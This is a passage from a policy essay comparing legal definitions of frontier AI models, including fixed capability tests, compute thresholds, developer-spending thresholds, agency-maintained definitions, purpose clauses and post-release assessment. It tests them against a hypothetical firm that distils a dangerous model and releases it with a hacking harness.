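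Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one, and the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these abilities. A law could require every developer above a certain size to test for them, but then size would determine who has to comply, at least at first.

Still, this objection succeeds for a law with one narrow purpose. A law meant only to keep powerful hacking tools away from amateurs has to treat models alike only with respect to hacking, so the test doesn't need to cover pathogens. It still matters that the score varies with the harness, that success in a simulation may not lead to harm, and that the test will become outdated. A set of narrow tests can define a few narrow dangers for a while, which may be all that some legislatures want.

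### Whether assessment only moves the problem

Assessors use the same benchmarks and simulations that a statute would, so letting them decide might replace a clear but flawed rule with an unclear one that has the same flaws. Pistillo and colleagues note that test questions can get into training data and that small changes to a prompt can alter the results. Evaluators also have not agreed on which benchmarks to use or when in a model's life to test it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that such measures inevitably become less reliable once developers optimize for them. It cites OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally ended up in the training data.

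Much of this criticism is right. The argument against activity-specific tests shows that one kind of definition fails, but it doesn't prove that assessment succeeds. Still, assessors can correct some errors that a fixed test can't. After finding that Astra had relied on its training data in one ExploitBench task, OpenAI built a newer version of the test. If a statute had set a pass mark on the original version, Astra's perfect score would have determined its legal status regardless of how the model got it.

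The two kinds of law also differ in how mistakes are corrected. If an assessor wrongly clears a model under a standard such as "could materially contribute to 50 deaths", the finding is legally wrong, and the assessor can correct it when better evidence arrives. But if a dangerous model scores below a statutory pass mark, its exemption is legally correct until the legislature changes the test.

This advantage exists only if assessors have access to the records, the skill to build a better test and a reason to look for errors. An assessor who only reads off a benchmark score gives developers less certainty than a statute would, with no better fit. The essay on measurement proposes several evaluators with different incentives, and sunset clauses under which a benchmark lapses unless someone revalidates it. A statute with a fixed test could also have a sunset clause, but it would have to specify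 what applies after the test lapses, or the law might cover nobody.

### Certainty and fit

A company may prefer a rule it can predict and follow, even if another would fit better, because it has to plan a training run, raise money and sign contracts long before an assessor sees the model. Clear rules also protect companies from hostile officials, which is a serious concern after the June order that restricted Anthropic's models without a stated standard. Schuett and colleagues favour starting with broad principles, but they accept that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce. Their preference rests on several assumptions, including that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They say a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if those assumptions are wrong.

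This argument supports compute thresholds better than it supports activity-specific tests. LawAI observes that a developer will typically know whether a compute threshold applies to it, because models often differ greatly in the compute they use. A developer can't know a test score until it has a model to test, and a result near the pass mark may depend on chance.

A precise rule also helps people who want to stay just outside it. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the Soviet Union then used a system that sent missiles into an orbital path but brought them down before they completed a circuit, which the treaty didn't forbid. Developers could exploit a published test in the same way.

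But certainty should probably take priority when people can go to prison for breaking a law. A legislature might reasonably choose a fixed test even though it will miss some dangerous models, because the alternative is to punish people who couldn't have known they were breaking the law. The argument establishes that such a test isn't a general definition, but that doesn't mean a legislature should never use one.

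### A small firm copies a strong model

The following hypothetical shows how five other designs would handle a case that a fixed test misses. A firm with 15 employees downloads a 70-billion-parameter model with public weights. Another company trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. As an ordinary customer of a large laboratory, the firm then collects 40 billion tokens of answers about programming and networks from the laboratory's best model, which took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and which assessors have already found dangerous. At $10 per million tokens, the answers cost $400,000. Training the downloaded model on them takes another 1.7 × 10²² operations.

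The firm also writes a harness that runs many copies of the model at once and automatically checks whether each exploit works. The model completes a simulated network attack in 60 per cent of runs with this harness, about as often as the laboratory's model, but in only 20 per cent with the plain harness that a statute specifies. The statute's pass mark is 50 per cent. The firm has spent $3 million in total, and it publishes the weights and the harness.

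The firm fine-tuned a smaller model and used unusually large amounts of compute at inference, which are two of the four methods that *Beyond Training* lists for reaching frontier capability below a compute threshold. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that many improvements made after training are equivalent to using five times as much training compute, and some to using more than 20 times as much. Twenty times 6.3 × 10²⁴ is about 1.3 × 10²⁶, which would put the firm's model above California's threshold if the law counted equivalent compute. The estimates make the hypothetical plausible, although they predate current models and the gains depend on the task.

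### A compute filter followed by assessment

Pistillo and colleagues, who would use a compute threshold as a first filter, describe two ways to combine it with capability evaluations. A law could require evaluations only for models above the threshold, so nobody would have to evaluate the firm's model. Or it could let an evaluation alone bring a model within the law, as the EU does. Officials could then act against the firm's model, but only if they learned of it before the firm published the weights.

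Legislators could extend the filter to copies. LawAI suggests that paperwork duties needn't apply separately to similar models, but that rules meant to prevent a particular use may have to cover derivatives and distillations. New York's RAISE Act originally covered some distilled models, but Maldonado reports that the March 2026 amendments removed this coverage. The original provision would not have covered this firm anyway, because it applied only if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million.

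A better rule for this case would require an assessment before anyone published the weights of a model trained largely on the outputs of a model that assessors had found dangerous, regardless of cost or compute. The rule would be hard to enforce because the firm might not admit where its training data came from. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that regulators in the three jurisdictions it compares depend on the compute figures that developers report. None has an independent technical way to check whether someone has used distillation to get around a threshold. In the hypothetical, the best evidence would be the laboratory's customer records.

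### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The law could then address risks that no test of a model would reveal, such as a company's failure to vet its employees or protect a secret training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

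Under this approach, regulators wouldn't have to decide whether a fine-tuned or re-equipped model counts as a new one, because the company would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of its models or systems. Regulators could also consider how a company's models work together, for example when a skilled agent with no sensitive knowledge of pathogens is paired with a generally weak model that has that knowledge. If a company split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, regulators could borrow the tests of common control from banking law.

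But an entity-based rule doesn't determine which models are dangerous. It can require a large company to test and secure its models, while an order to stop a particular model still needs a standard for that model. The sample wording is also vague where it defines the research that counts towards the $1 billion. It does so partly by the aim of reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which resembles the definition in the superintelligence bill. The vagueness matters less here, since few companies with an AI budget that large would be unsure whether they were covered.

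The small firm spent less than a three-hundredth of the threshold, so the law would not apply to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this gap. They think entity-based regulation would still be necessary if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, but it might not be adequate, and they say they have no very good answer for the remaining systems. LawAI prefers to combine compute thresholds with other measures, at least for now, though a simple compute threshold would also miss this firm.

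An entity-based law could still apply to the laboratory whose model the firm copied. Regulators could require large developers to look for customers who collect answers on a scale that suggests distillation, such as a 15-person firm collecting 40 billion tokens. The laboratory might then cut the firm off before the firm had enough data to train on. None of the other designs would allow intervention so early.

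### A definition that CAISI keeps current

Maldonado wants CAISI to maintain a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. Such a definition need not exempt a firm for being small or using little compute. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) also wants capability-based designations in coordination with CAISI. He argues that only the federal government can guarantee a single, up-to-date standard across state and national borders.

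Whether the definition covered the firm would depend on whether CAISI assessed the model alone or the whole system, because the model is unimpressive with a plain harness but dangerous with the firm's own. Sexton warns that rules for models won't cover agentic systems such as OpenAI Codex and the open-source OpenClaw, so a definition limited to models could miss the firm's release for the same reason the fixed test did.

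The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* covers general-purpose systems as well as models, if they are at most a year behind the leaders on a wide range of general benchmarks. That margin is clearer than the EU's "match or exceed". But the firm's system is good mainly at hacking, so it would probably score too low on those benchmarks to qualify.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a broader definition, which includes systems at the frontier of a specialized field and has no fixed compute threshold. Whether a system is covered depends partly on its tools, permissions and operating environment. The firm's system would easily fit this definition. The definition works well for describing a field of research, but it would be hard to use in a statute, because a company could become covered after a customer gave its product access to a new tool.

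CAISI would also need to find out about the firm's system. Sexton notes that CAISI works with some developers voluntarily, and a firm that had never dealt with it might publish without asking. Maldonado's definition would therefore need to come with a duty for developers to check their systems against the definition before releasing the weights. That could be expensive for a small firm, unless CAISI provided a cheap preliminary test and examined only the systems that did well on it.

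### Purpose clauses

A purpose clause states in a law's text what the law is for. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends such clauses for compute thresholds that are likely to end up in court, and says the clauses can also instruct judges to interpret every provision in light of the purpose. The paper acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work, although they have been key to the reasoning in some important court decisions.

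These clauses are most useful when a law's wording is ambiguous. Suppose a statute covers any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations "to develop". The firm's model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, including the original training by another company. But the firm couldn't have built it without the laboratory's model, which took 3 × 10²⁶. A court could reasonably include or exclude those operations, and a clause about preventing the spread of dangerous hacking abilities would be a reason to include them.

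If the statute expressly counted only the model's own training, the clause wouldn't help, because 6.3 × 10²⁴ is below the threshold on any reading. In the Rio case, the music industry suggested creative interpretations that would have better served the act's purpose, but the court rejected them as contrary to the act's plain language.

LawAI suggests using purpose clauses to limit how an agency may update a definition. One of its examples would allow the agency to add only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain, or that materially and substantially increase the risk of a named harm. The firm's model only equals the laboratory's at hacking, so it isn't the most advanced in that domain. But it probably increases the risk of a cyberattack substantially, because anyone can run it without the laboratory's safeguards. The agency could therefore extend the law to models like it,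 though probably not before this firm had published.

### Assessment after release

Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argues that regulators rely too much on tests before release. Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of several technology companies, says testers would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that don't exist yet. He would keep these tests as a baseline but focus the law on continuous, independent assessment of what systems do in the real world. He compares this to criminal law, which punishes people for what they do even though everyone is capable of committing a crime.

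His comparison with people works better for ordinary harms than for rare and enormous ones. The law already restricts some capabilities before anyone misuses them. For example, a laboratory has to register before it can keep Ebola virus. An AI system, unlike a person, can also be copied a million times overnight. If a system could help someone release a pathogen, real-world evidence of harm might arrive only after people had started to die.

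Assessment after release is also less developed than testing before it. Issues in Science and Technology describes a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring of deployed systems still lacks established methods and even common terminology. Assessment after release is more developed in medical regulation, where the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI-enabled devices calls for a plan that sets out in advance how a system may change after release and how the company will check each change.

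If the small firm had offered its model as an online service, an assessor could have examined the model together with its harness and required changes when its hacking ability became clear. But the firm published the weights, so people can run the model unobserved on their own computers. Investigators might not connect the model to an attack until thousands of copies were in circulation. The government could still prosecute attackers and warn likely targets. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that if dangerous abilities spread this widely, massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be justified, probably including the use of frontier models for defence.
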